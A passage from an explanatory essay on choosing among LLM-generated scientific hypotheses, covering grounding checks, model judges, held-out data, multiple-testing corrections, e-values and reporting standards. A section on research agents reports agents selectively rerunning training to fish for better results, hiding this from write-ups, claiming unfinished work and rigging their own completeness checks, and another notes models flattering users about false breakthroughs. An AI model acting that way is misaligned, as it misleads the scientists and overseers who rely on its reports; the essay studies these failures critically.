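The method added 10.3 terms per query on average, and 46.5 percent of them had no support in any relevant document. Query2doc, which adds a passage written by a model, added 43 terms, of which 65.6 percent had no support. Search quality was about the same for both. But a separate rule excludes poorly grounded terms before the final selection, and nobody has tested the parts of the method separately, so the penalty for recurrence may contribute little.

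### Choosing hypotheses by grounding

Xiong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Reliable Scientific Hypothesis Generation*, tested grounding on hypotheses. Their benchmark, TruthHypo, has 2,024 questions about the relationship between a chemical and a gene, a disease and a gene, or two genes. The model must choose between two opposite relationships, such as stimulating and inhibiting, or say that there is none. The known relationships come from papers published from 2024 onwards, after the models' training data ended, and each one appears in several papers.

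Their detector, KnowHD, works as follows:

1. A language model splits the hypothesis and its rationale into single claims.
2. For each claim, a program retrieves papers published before 2023, entries from a database of known biomedical relationships, or both.
3. A language model decides whether the retrieved material fully supports the claim.
4. The groundedness score is the share of claims with support.

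Xiong and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini generate five candidate answers per question and compared two ways of choosing among them. They also tried a single answer at temperature zero.

| Sources given to the model | Single answer | Majority vote | Highest groundedness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.8% | 61.9% | 59.8% |
| Database | 58.7% | 60.6% | 61.5% |
| Papers | 56.7% | 56.8% | 58.9% |
| Both | 59.9% | 60.5% | 63.4% |

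With both sources, choosing by groundedness beat voting by 2.9 percentage points, or about 59 questions. But the best grounded result was only 1.6 points better than a plain vote without sources. The gain is modest, the model is old, and the vote had only five candidates.

A high groundedness score was also only moderately informative. With both sources, GPT-4o-mini correctly answered 61.0 percent of all the chemical and gene questions, and 72.8 percent of those where groundedness exceeded 80 percent. This gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.7, similar to the ratios for agreement between runs on graduate science questions. The benchmark may also mark some true hypotheses as wrong, because "no relation" means only that the database contains no direct link.

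Two experts then compared 54 pairs of open-ended hypotheses, each pairing a well-grounded hypothesis with a poorly grounded one. They judged the well-grounded one more likely to be true in 32 pairs (59 percent). The reported p-value of 0.027 matches a one-sided test that treats the shares for the two kinds of hypothesis as separate samples, although they must add up to 100 percent. A two-sided binomial test gives a p-value of about 0.22, so this result could easily be due to chance.

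### What if the hypothesis is new?

A new hypothesis may lack support in the literature because it is new. In *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, King (2026) gives the example of Don Swanson, who in 1986 connected separate bodies of research on fish oil, blood viscosity and Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, and proposed a link between fish oil and the syndrome. No publication had connected the two directly, so a literature search would have found support for each step but not for the conclusion.

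The check should therefore cover the premises and leave the conclusion to later tests. The premises also need to be stated precisely. Papers about fungi support the claim that itraconazole disrupts cell membranes, so a careless search could approve the false rationale that GPT-4 gave for the drug pair that scored highest in the screen. A precise search would have shown that the rationale was false, but a filter that then discarded the hypothesis would have lost that pair. When a premise is false, the filter should stop counting it as support and check whether anything else supports the hypothesis.

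Comparing citations across repeated runs can reveal some misdescribed papers. If two runs cite the same paper for incompatible findings, at least one of the descriptions is wrong. Confirming that the paper exists would not reveal this error. The comparison takes little effort, but it can't detect a misreading that every run repeats, so someone should still read the papers behind the few most important claims.

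### Can language models judge hypotheses?

A model can also compare hypotheses directly. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Towards an AI co-scientist*, describe a Google system in which Gemini 2.0 generates hypotheses, reviews them and ranks them in a tournament. Each hypothesis starts with an Elo rating of 1200. Elo is a system for rating chess players, in which a player with rating A has an expected score against a player with rating B of

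1 / [1 + 10^((B − A)/400)].

A hypothesis rated 1400 should beat one rated 1200 about 76 percent of the time. After each match the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, and both change more if the result was unexpected. The system compares top-ranked hypotheses through debates of several turns and lower-ranked ones in a single step. It tends to match similar hypotheses against each other, which should help separate close variants of an idea.

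To check the ratings, Gottweis and colleagues ran the system on GPQA Diamond. Higher-rated answers tended to be right more often, and the top-rated answer was right on 78.4 percent of questions. They compared the system's accuracy with the average for 32 ordinary Gemini answers per question, not with a vote among those answers, so the test doesn't show whether a tournament beats voting.

On open research goals, the ratings rose as the system spent more time on a problem. This is weak evidence that the hypotheses improved, because the same system produced both the hypotheses and the ratings. Gottweis and colleagues warn that the ratings may not reflect accuracy or what scientists value. Extra matches between hypotheses have the same limitation as extra votes, because a false idea will keep winning if Gemini is biased toward it.

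Models have done poorly when researchers compared their judgement with experts' judgement. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers had clear preferences. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with those preferences 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for other researchers. The margin of error for each model was about 10 points, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

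These scores measure whether models share experts' preferences, not whether a proposal would have worked. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because they could discuss their disagreements in pairs before settling their scores. Researchers agreed with each other just 53 percent of the time before discussion and before the team kept only the confident judgements. Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on pairs of proposals that addressed different questions, but a hypothesis filter usually has to compare answers to the same question.

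Looking things up may improve a model's judgement. *The Scientific Research Taste Benchmark (SciTaste-Bench)* (2026) tested how well models judged 300 papers from six disciplines. Fable 5 and three Qwen models scored roughly 20–33 without structured tools and 47–52 with them, which is still only a D on the benchmark's grading scale.

Models may be better at designing tests than at choosing ideas. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those in a leading political scientist's published work, but mostly fail to pick better questions. If the same holds in other fields, a second model is more useful for finding objections and proposing tests than for deciding which hypothesis is true.

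### Why the original data can't test the hypothesis

Suppose a table records 20 blood markers for 100 patients, and none of the markers has anything to do with how the patients respond to a drug. If someone tests each marker at the 5 percent level, and the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64 percent.

Suppose a language model reads the table and proposes a hypothesis in each of 50 runs. It might name the marker with the strongest accidental correlation in 45 of them. This 90 percent recurrence rate shows that the pattern is easy to see in the table, but it is not evidence that the pattern exists in other patients, because all 50 runs read the same 100 records. A p-value computed from that table is not evidence of this either, because the model picked the marker for its fit to those data.

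The usual solution is to hold some data back. The model sees records from some of the patients, and a researcher then writes down the marker, the direction of the effect and the planned analysis before anyone looks at the remaining patients' records. If the researcher tests one false hypothesis this way, the probability of a false positive is 5 percent, as intended.

Testing several hypotheses on the held-out data again raises the chance of a false positive, so each test needs a stricter threshold. With 20 hypotheses, the Bonferroni correction lowers the threshold to 0.0025, and the probability of at least one false positive falls to 1 − 0.9975²⁰, or about 4.9 percent.

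The Bonferroni correction can be too strict when every hypothesis that passes will be tested again. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false positives among the hypotheses that pass. With 20 hypotheses and a 5% limit, it ranks the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank k at which the p-value is no more than 0.05k/20, and accepts every hypothesis up to that rank. Suppose the four smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007 and 0.03, and the rest are above 0.05. The Bonferroni correction accepts only the first hypothesis. Benjamini–Hochberg accepts the first three, because the limits for the first four ranks are 0.0025, 0.005, 0.0075 and 0.01.

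The number of tests should include every analysis anyone tried, even those with null results. It need not include hypotheses that the frequency filter removed before anyone looked at the held-out data, because their removal didn't depend on that data.

Held-out data can still mislead, because the model may have memorised a public dataset during training. Results that were collected after the training data ended, or never published, avoid this problem. The co-scientist team had such results when they asked their system how certain genetic elements come to exist in many species of bacteria. The system proposed that the elements interact with the tails of different viruses that infect bacteria, which matched experiments that a research group had finished but not published. This is a single success, and earlier papers may have pointed towards the answer.

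New data can also share the old data's biases. If doctors prescribe a drug mainly to healthier patients, the drug will look protective in both halves of a hospital's records. Data from a different hospital help only if doctors there prescribe differently.

### Testing one hypothesis in several ways

A hypothesis usually has several consequences, and a series of tests can check them one at a time. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes POPPER, a system that automates this process. One language-model agent identifies a measurable consequence of the hypothesis and designs a test for it, and another agent runs the test on data.

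Stopping as soon as a test succeeds would produce many false positives. POPPER avoids this by using e-values, which are measures of evidence that average at most 1 if there is no real effect. One standard way to convert a p-value is

e = 1 / (2√p).

The system multiplies the e-values and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches 20. If the hypothesis is false and each test is valid given the earlier ones, the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, however many tests the system runs.

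For example, p-values of 0.02 and 0.04 give e-values of about 3.5 and 2.5, with a product of 8.8. That isn't enough to pass, so testing continues. A third p-value of 0.03 adds a factor of 2.9 and brings the product to about 25, which is enough. If the third p-value had been 0.5, the factor would have been 0.7 and the product would have fallen to 6.3.

This guarantee covers errors due to chance, but not errors due to testing a consequence that could hold even if the hypothesis were false. Suppose the agent tests the false hypothesis that a drug prevents dementia by checking whether people who take it have less dementia, better memory scores and fewer care-home admissions. If healthier people are more likely to take the drug, they would do better on all three, and the product would grow quickly even though the hypothesis is false. The agent should choose tests that would come out differently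 if the most likely alternative explanation were true.

Repeated runs are also useful for analysing experimental data. In *Robin* (2025), Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues describe a system of the same name that proposed the glaucoma drug ripasudil as a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of sight loss. Human scientists did the laboratory work. An agent then analysed the data in several independent runs, and the system combined their conclusions.

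Agreement is more useful here than in voting on an untested hypothesis, because every run works from measurements that the model did not produce. It can catch coding mistakes and conclusions that depend on one arbitrary choice. But all the runs share the same samples, so agreement can't reveal a faulty assay, and more analyses can't replace repeating the experiment. The ripasudil tests also used cells in a laboratory, and their results may not carry over to patients.

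### When a proof settles the question

Mathematics has a more decisive check. As King notes, proof establishes mathematical claims, while claims in empirical science depend on experiment. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AI system AlphaProof solved three of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems and produced machine-checked proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker tests every step of a proof against fixed logical rules.

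Formal proofs don't need a vote, because a valid proof is equally valid whether it turns up in one run or in all of them. Filtering by frequency would do harm. If each run has a 0.1 percent chance of finding a valid proof, 5,000 runs will find at least one about 99 percent of the time, but any ordinary threshold would discard it. A person then only has to confirm that the formal statement means what everyone thinks it means.

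Some other fields come close to this. A program can check a hypothesis about a complete table of results, as in Yang and Shi's study, or measure whether new code runs faster. Where such a check is easy to run, the best approach is to generate many varied candidates and check them all. Most hypotheses in biology and medicine can't be checked this way, so researchers have to use the earlier checks to choose the few worth testing in an experiment.

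### From 50 runs to one experiment

Suppose a laboratory wants to know why itraconazole slows some tumour cells, and it can run only one experiment.

1. **Generate.** The laboratory collects 50 runs with ten different wordings. After merging, they contain 30 proposed mechanisms.
2. **Filter by frequency.** It keeps the eight mechanisms that appear in at least 20 percent of runs, and adds two of the others at random.
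3. **Check the premises.** A researcher looks up every supporting claim. Two mechanisms have no support left once the false claims are gone, so eight remain.
4. **Look for objections.** A model from another company lists alternative explanations and suggests tests. One mechanism turns out to make no prediction that the laboratory could check, which leaves seven.
5. **Test on held-out data.** The laboratory has unpublished measurements of how strongly the drug slows various cell lines, which no prompt included. For each mechanism, the researcher writes down which lines should respond most. With seven tests, the threshold is 0.05/7, or about 0.007. Two mechanisms pass: blocking the Hedgehog growth signal and blocking cholesterol transport.
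6. **Run an experiment that separates them.** The laboratory disables the Hedgehog pathway in one of the responsive cell lines and adds the drug. If the drug works by blocking Hedgehog, it should no longer slow the cells. If it works by blocking cholesterol transport, it should still slow them.

The last step follows the approach of Adam, a robot scientist for yeast genetics that King and colleagues built in the 2000s. Adam kept a list of competing hypotheses, chose experiments that would distinguish between them, and revised the probability of each one based on the results.

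The laboratory can do the same for the Hedgehog hypothesis. Suppose the hypothesis starts with a probability of 5 percent. The ratio for recurrence is in the range found on graduate science questions, and the ratio for grounding comes from TruthHypo. Suppose a true hypothesis passes the check against held-out data 60 percent of the time and a false one passes 10 percent of the time. The 10 percent figure is well above the nominal threshold because of possible confounding. Finally, suppose the drug stops working in the experiment 80 percent of the time if the hypothesis is true and 5 percent of the time if it is false.

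| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| It recurs in many runs | 1.5 | 7% |
| The literature supports its premises | 1.7 | 12% |
| It passes on held-out data | 6 | 45% |
| The experiment gives the predicted result | 16 | 93% |

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the pieces of evidence are independent. Recurrence and grounding both draw on the published literature, so the table probably overstates their combined effect. If the experiment instead shows that the drug still slows the cells, the probability falls from 45 to about 14 percent, and the cholesterol hypothesis becomes the better one to test next.

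## What goes wrong when filtered outputs are reported as scientific findings?

A laboratory that stops before the experiment has only a ranked list of hypotheses, which it can easily describe as if they were experimental results. Suppose a laboratory prompts a model 50 times to explain why itraconazole slows some tumour cells. In 35 runs, the model's answer is that the drug blocks the Hedgehog growth signal, and in the other 15, that it blocks cholesterol transport. The laboratory's paper could misreport these counts in at least four ways.

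| Misreading | Sentence in the imagined paper | Corrected sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Runs treated as observations | "Hedgehog had significantly more support than cholesterol transport (n = 50, p = 0.007)." | "The model named Hedgehog in 35 of 50 runs and cholesterol transport in 15. We have not tested either mechanism in cells." |
| Recurrence rate treated as the probability of truth | "There is a 70 percent probability that the drug acts through Hedgehog." | "The model named Hedgehog in 70 percent of runs (95% interval 56–81%). We do not know how often hypotheses with this rate turn out to be true." |
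| Repeated output called a replication | "The finding replicated in a second batch of 50 runs." | "A second batch of 50 runs gave a similar rate. No laboratory has tested the hypothesis." |
| Choices made after seeing the results | "The hypothesis passed our threshold of 60 percent." | "We tried three prompts, which gave rates of 38, 44 and 70 percent, and then chose the third prompt and the threshold." |

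The p-value in the first row is arithmetically correct. If the model had no preference between the two mechanisms, a split at least as uneven as 35 to 15 would occur in about 0.7 percent of batches. The split is good evidence about the model, but the runs included no measurements of cells. Using 500 runs with the same 70/30 split would lower the p-value below 10⁻¹⁸ without adding any data on tumours.

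Psychologists face the same problem when they substitute model answers for those of human participants. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that runs with fresh contexts may be independent draws from one model's distribution, but that counting them as participants inflates the sample size and makes the confidence intervals too narrow. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers to count only independent units, such as distinct prompts. If the 50 runs used ten wordings, the sample size is closer to 10 than to 50 for a claim about how the model responds to new wordings, and it is zero for a claim about tumour cells.

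Recurrence rates can also add up to more than 100 percent, unlike the probabilities of competing explanations. In Hammad and Sanz's physics test, the tuned model's rates add up to 194 percent because each run could return several hypotheses.

The third misreading is to treat repeatability as replication, which needs new measurements. If a second batch of model outputs gives a similar vote count, that shows only that the first count was not a fluke of sampling.

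The fourth misreading is hard for a reader to detect. Suppose the model has a 40 percent chance of naming Hedgehog in each run, however the prompt is worded. Someone who tries ten wordings, with 50 runs each, still has about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one wording that produces Hedgehog in half the runs or more. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) warns that researchers without a good basis for such choices could reach essentially any result. The temptation to try more wordings is greater than the temptation to try more analyses in a clinical study, because ten extra batches of runs cost very little.

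### How people come to believe in a false discovery

The person running the model is often the first to believe a misreading. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, which eggsyntax posted on the forum LessWrong in September 2025, describes a common pattern. Someone who has never published in a field develops an idea with a model, in a long conversation or with the model's memory on. The model helps with the code or mathematics, and its replies affirm that the idea is a breakthrough. They may even present the user's doubts as a sign that the idea is valid.

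The post proposes three checks:

1. Give a written summary to a strong model that has no memory of the earlier conversation, without saying whose idea it is. Decide in advance how much weight its answer will carry.
2. State a specific, quantitative hypothesis, register its predictions, and run an experiment that could show it to be false.
3. Write the shortest clear version of the idea, and ask other people for feedback on it and on the test results.

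Charlie Steiner, one of several commenters who objected, replied that the second check sets an unrealistic standard for what counts as science, since scientists also build equipment, collect observations and explain existing results. Steiner would ask whether the person knows the state of the art and has done the hard work of making the idea useful to other scientists. Eggsyntax largely agreed, but feared that readers who had fooled themselves would think any exception applied to them. Steiner is right about science in general, but the objection matters less for a claim such as "this drug works by blocking Hedgehog", which makes predictions that a laboratory can test.

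Other commenters doubted the first check. One tried the post's prompt on a deliberately dubious essay arguing that ageing extends lifespan. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised the essay, even on a fresh account, while GPT-5 was more critical. Another commenter pointed out that models readily agree that an idea is novel, and suggested asking them to search for earlier work instead. The essay tests were single trials of models that have since been replaced, so they show only that a fresh conversation doesn't guarantee honest criticism.

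The post is also weak evidence of how common the problem is. It gives no count of cases, and its estimate that models have increased the number of such beliefs about tenfold is, in the author's words, a "wild guess".

### Why does asking the same model again reassure people?

A model's next answer depends on everything already in the conversation, including the user's enthusiasm and the model's own earlier praise. The post therefore warns against showing an outside criticism to the model that helped develop the idea, because the model will probably argue the criticism away.

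Running a model again in a new conversation removes the influence of the earlier conversation, but the model's tendencies remain. Suppose a model approves 90 percent of true hypotheses and 80 percent of false ones. Its approval has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, which raises a hypothesis's probability of being true from 5 percent to 5.6 percent. Asking ten more times adds little evidence, but a user who then has eleven approvals may feel much more confident.

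Models can be unreliable at checking even simple facts about their own output. *GhostCite* (2026) tested 13 models and found that they fabricated between 14 and 95 percent of the citations they produced. When asked whether citations were valid, they were right 38 percent of the time on average, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. Well-known titles recurred across runs, so a vote on references would favour famous papers whether or not they were relevant.

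### Invented references in published papers

None of the papers in this part is known to have used a frequency filter. They show the wider hazard of authors and reviewers letting unchecked model output into the scientific record.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the largest estimate, based on a check of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some real references fail to match a database because of formatting errors or missing entries, so the paper uses the failure rate from before language models became common as a baseline and attributes the later excess to hallucination. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39 percent of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91 percent on SSRN, which hosts mainly social science. Extending the trend to the end of the year gives an estimate of 146,932 invented references for 2025 across four collections.

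This method estimates a total without identifying which references are invented. Studies that looked for individual cases also found a rise:

- A study in *The Lancet*, which *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises, found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. About one paper in 2,828 had one in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026.
- Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found nearly 300 affected papers at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. One conference, EMNLP 2025, had accepted more than 100 of them for its main programme or its Findings volume.
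- *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) confirmed 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of a computing-education conference and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

Published cases of invented references show that peer review provides little protection against an error that anyone could find with a search. Reviewers are even less likely to notice that a recurrence rate came from the best of ten prompts. Most papers contain no invented references, and a paper with one may still have sound results.

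### Fabricated signals in biological data

In an opinion article covered by ScienceAlert, computational biologist Thomas Burger considers ten uses of generative AI in biology and distinguishes model outputs that scientists will test from synthetic data that they use directly as evidence. A bad drug suggestion wastes time and money, but the drug still has to work in an experiment. If a model fills in missing measurements or cleans up a raw signal, its errors become part of the evidence and can create an effect that was never there or hide a real one.

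Burger describes a plausible risk but doesn't measure how often it occurs. The closest example is AlphaFold 3, whose developers reported that it can invent structure in disordered parts of proteins, although users can look for low confidence scores as a warning. Under Burger's distinction, a frequency filter is safer when researchers use its output as a list of ideas to test than when they treat the runs as observations.

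### Research agents that overstate their results

Agents that run whole projects can make the same mistakes without a person noticing. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips to invent a better way to train a language model.

Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs, so random variation could make a useless method look better. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average. In its notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. After the researchers excluded these gains and accounted for slower training, Sol's method achieved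 15 percent of the improvement from a recent human method, and Fable 5's achieved none.

The agents kept the best results rather than the most common ones, so this was not a frequency filter. It is a real example of the fourth misreading, in which someone chooses what to report after seeing the results.

A larger test suggests that such problems are widespread. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents each write follow-ups to 15 scientific papers, in directions that scientists had proposed. Of the 135 follow-ups, 114 failed an integrity check; 90 of them did not match their code, and 68 claimed work that the agent had not completed. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra, had 11 of its 15 papers pass, while six agents had none pass, so the failure rate depends heavily on the model.

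The researchers also inspected the records of 64 submissions and found that the agent had checked its own work too leniently in 58. In one case, Fable 5 left four planned experiments off its schedule, then built its completeness check from the same schedule, so the check showed all 41 runs as complete. A model that reviews its own hypothesis can fail in the same way, because the review leaves out whatever the original answer left out.

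Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, traced 256 numerical claims from 18 of these papers. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different run, measure or experiment. This error is easy to make with frequency tables, because a paper can report a hypothesis's share of runs as its share of proposals, or the reverse.

Grading these papers did involve voting. GPT-6 Astra judged each submission four times, and a submission met a criterion only if at least three of the four judgments were positive. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues regraded 30 submissions with a different model and software, twice as many passed. The sample is small and the comparison can't show which judge was right, but it does show that the result of a vote among repeated runs of one judge can depend on which judge is used.

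Honest agents can also produce weak research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes a test in which agents worked for six days on two unpublished research questions. The agents completed all the engineering, but the scientists who had posed the questions rejected both papers.

### Can popular hypotheses reinforce themselves?

If models mostly propose popular hypotheses, scientists may publish more about those hypotheses, and later models will learn from the papers. The hypotheses would become more common without becoming better supported.

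A frequency filter could speed this up. Suppose, as an illustration, that 60 percent of the papers on a question favour hypothesis A and 40 percent favour B, and that a model proposes them in the same proportions. Each round of research doubles the number of papers, and each new paper favours the hypothesis it studies. If scientists write about whatever a single run proposes, A's share stays at about 60 percent. If they write only about the hypothesis that wins a vote, A's share rises to 80 percent after one round and 90 percent after two. A well-run test that contradicted A would break the cycle if someone published it.

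There is evidence for parts of this cycle:

- **Models favour what is already prominent.** When invented references named real researchers, Zhao and colleagues found that those researchers had 69 percent more publications than the authors of comparable real references.
- **AI use goes with narrower research.** Bisht and colleagues cite a study of 41.3 million papers in which scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as others, while AI adoption reduced the range of topics by 4.6 percent. The figures concern AI tools in general, and scientists who adopt AI may differ from others in many ways.
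- **Training on model output reduces variety.** Bisht and colleagues also cite experiments in which models trained on text from earlier models lost the rarer parts of the distribution.

Nobody has followed a hypothesis through the whole cycle, from a model's proposal to published papers and then to a later model's recurrence rates, so the idea that these steps connect is still conjecture. Jessica had already described a similar fear about popular methods of analysis in *Forking paths in LLMs for data analysis*, a 2024 post on a statistics blog. Researchers could test the idea by comparing the recurrence rates of the same hypotheses in successive models and checking whether the changes follow new evidence or only the number of new papers.

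### Registration and screening

Bisht and colleagues propose a public registry in which AI systems must record every hypothesis before any simulation or automated laboratory test begins. Clinical trials already have to be registered, and an automated system could register a hypothesis with a single software call. The registry would expose selective reporting and preserve a record of failed ideas, which journals rarely publish and future models could learn from.

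Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that it would be difficult to get everyone to agree on a central registry and comply with it. Laboratories may also want to keep their ideas from competitors. And because models produce hypotheses so easily, someone could register thousands and later point to the one that succeeded. Each entry should therefore list the hypotheses the laboratory will test and what result would count against each. The registry should also record outcomes, because a model trained on the hypotheses alone would learn only which ones are popular.

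For a frequency filter, registration works best in two stages. The researcher records the prompts, models, number of runs, merging rule and threshold before the first run. They then record the predictions after the filter produces its list but before any experiment. Exploratory runs are still useful for developing a prompt, as long as the researcher excludes them from the final counts.

Screening by preprint servers and journals appears to miss most invented references. ArXiv's moderation is not designed to check reference lists systematically. It rejects manuscripts with invented references more often than others, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8 percent of invented references still get through. They also tracked bioRxiv preprints that were later published in journals and found that 85.3 percent of the invented references remained in the published versions.

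Automatic checks could catch more, but people would have to review the results. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 as invented. Numbers would need similar review. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a program that traces numbers in a paper to the files they came from. Human reviewers agreed with the program on 78 of the 85 claims it certified. But it certified only about a quarter of all claims, and most of the rest were also traceable, so a journal that treated every uncertified number as false would reject a lot of honest work.

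### What should a paper report about its filter?

Most of the misreadings are easier to detect if the paper includes the following:

| Item | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|
| Exact model version and dates of the runs | A different version may rank the hypotheses differently. |
| Every prompt, including abandoned ones | The reported wording may be the one that gave the highest rate. |
| Temperature, other sampling settings, tools and memory | They affect how often the runs agree. |
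| Number of runs planned, completed and failed | Failed runs change the denominator. |
| Merging rule, and who or what applied it | A broad rule can make a vague claim look like agreement on a specific one. |
| Threshold, and when the researchers set it | They may have chosen it to include a favourite. |
| Full frequency table | The leading hypothesis may be barely ahead of the next. |
| Discarded hypotheses, with reasons | Other scientists may want to test the rare ones. |
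| External tests, including failures, or a statement that there were none | Only these tests bear directly on whether the hypothesis is true. |

Software can record most of these items automatically, but for the merging rule, someone has to decide what counts as the same hypothesis and write the decision down. Researchers should also publish the raw outputs where confidentiality allows. Readers may be unable to repeat the runs once a company withdraws the model, but with the raw outputs they can still merge the hypotheses differently and see whether the ranking changes.
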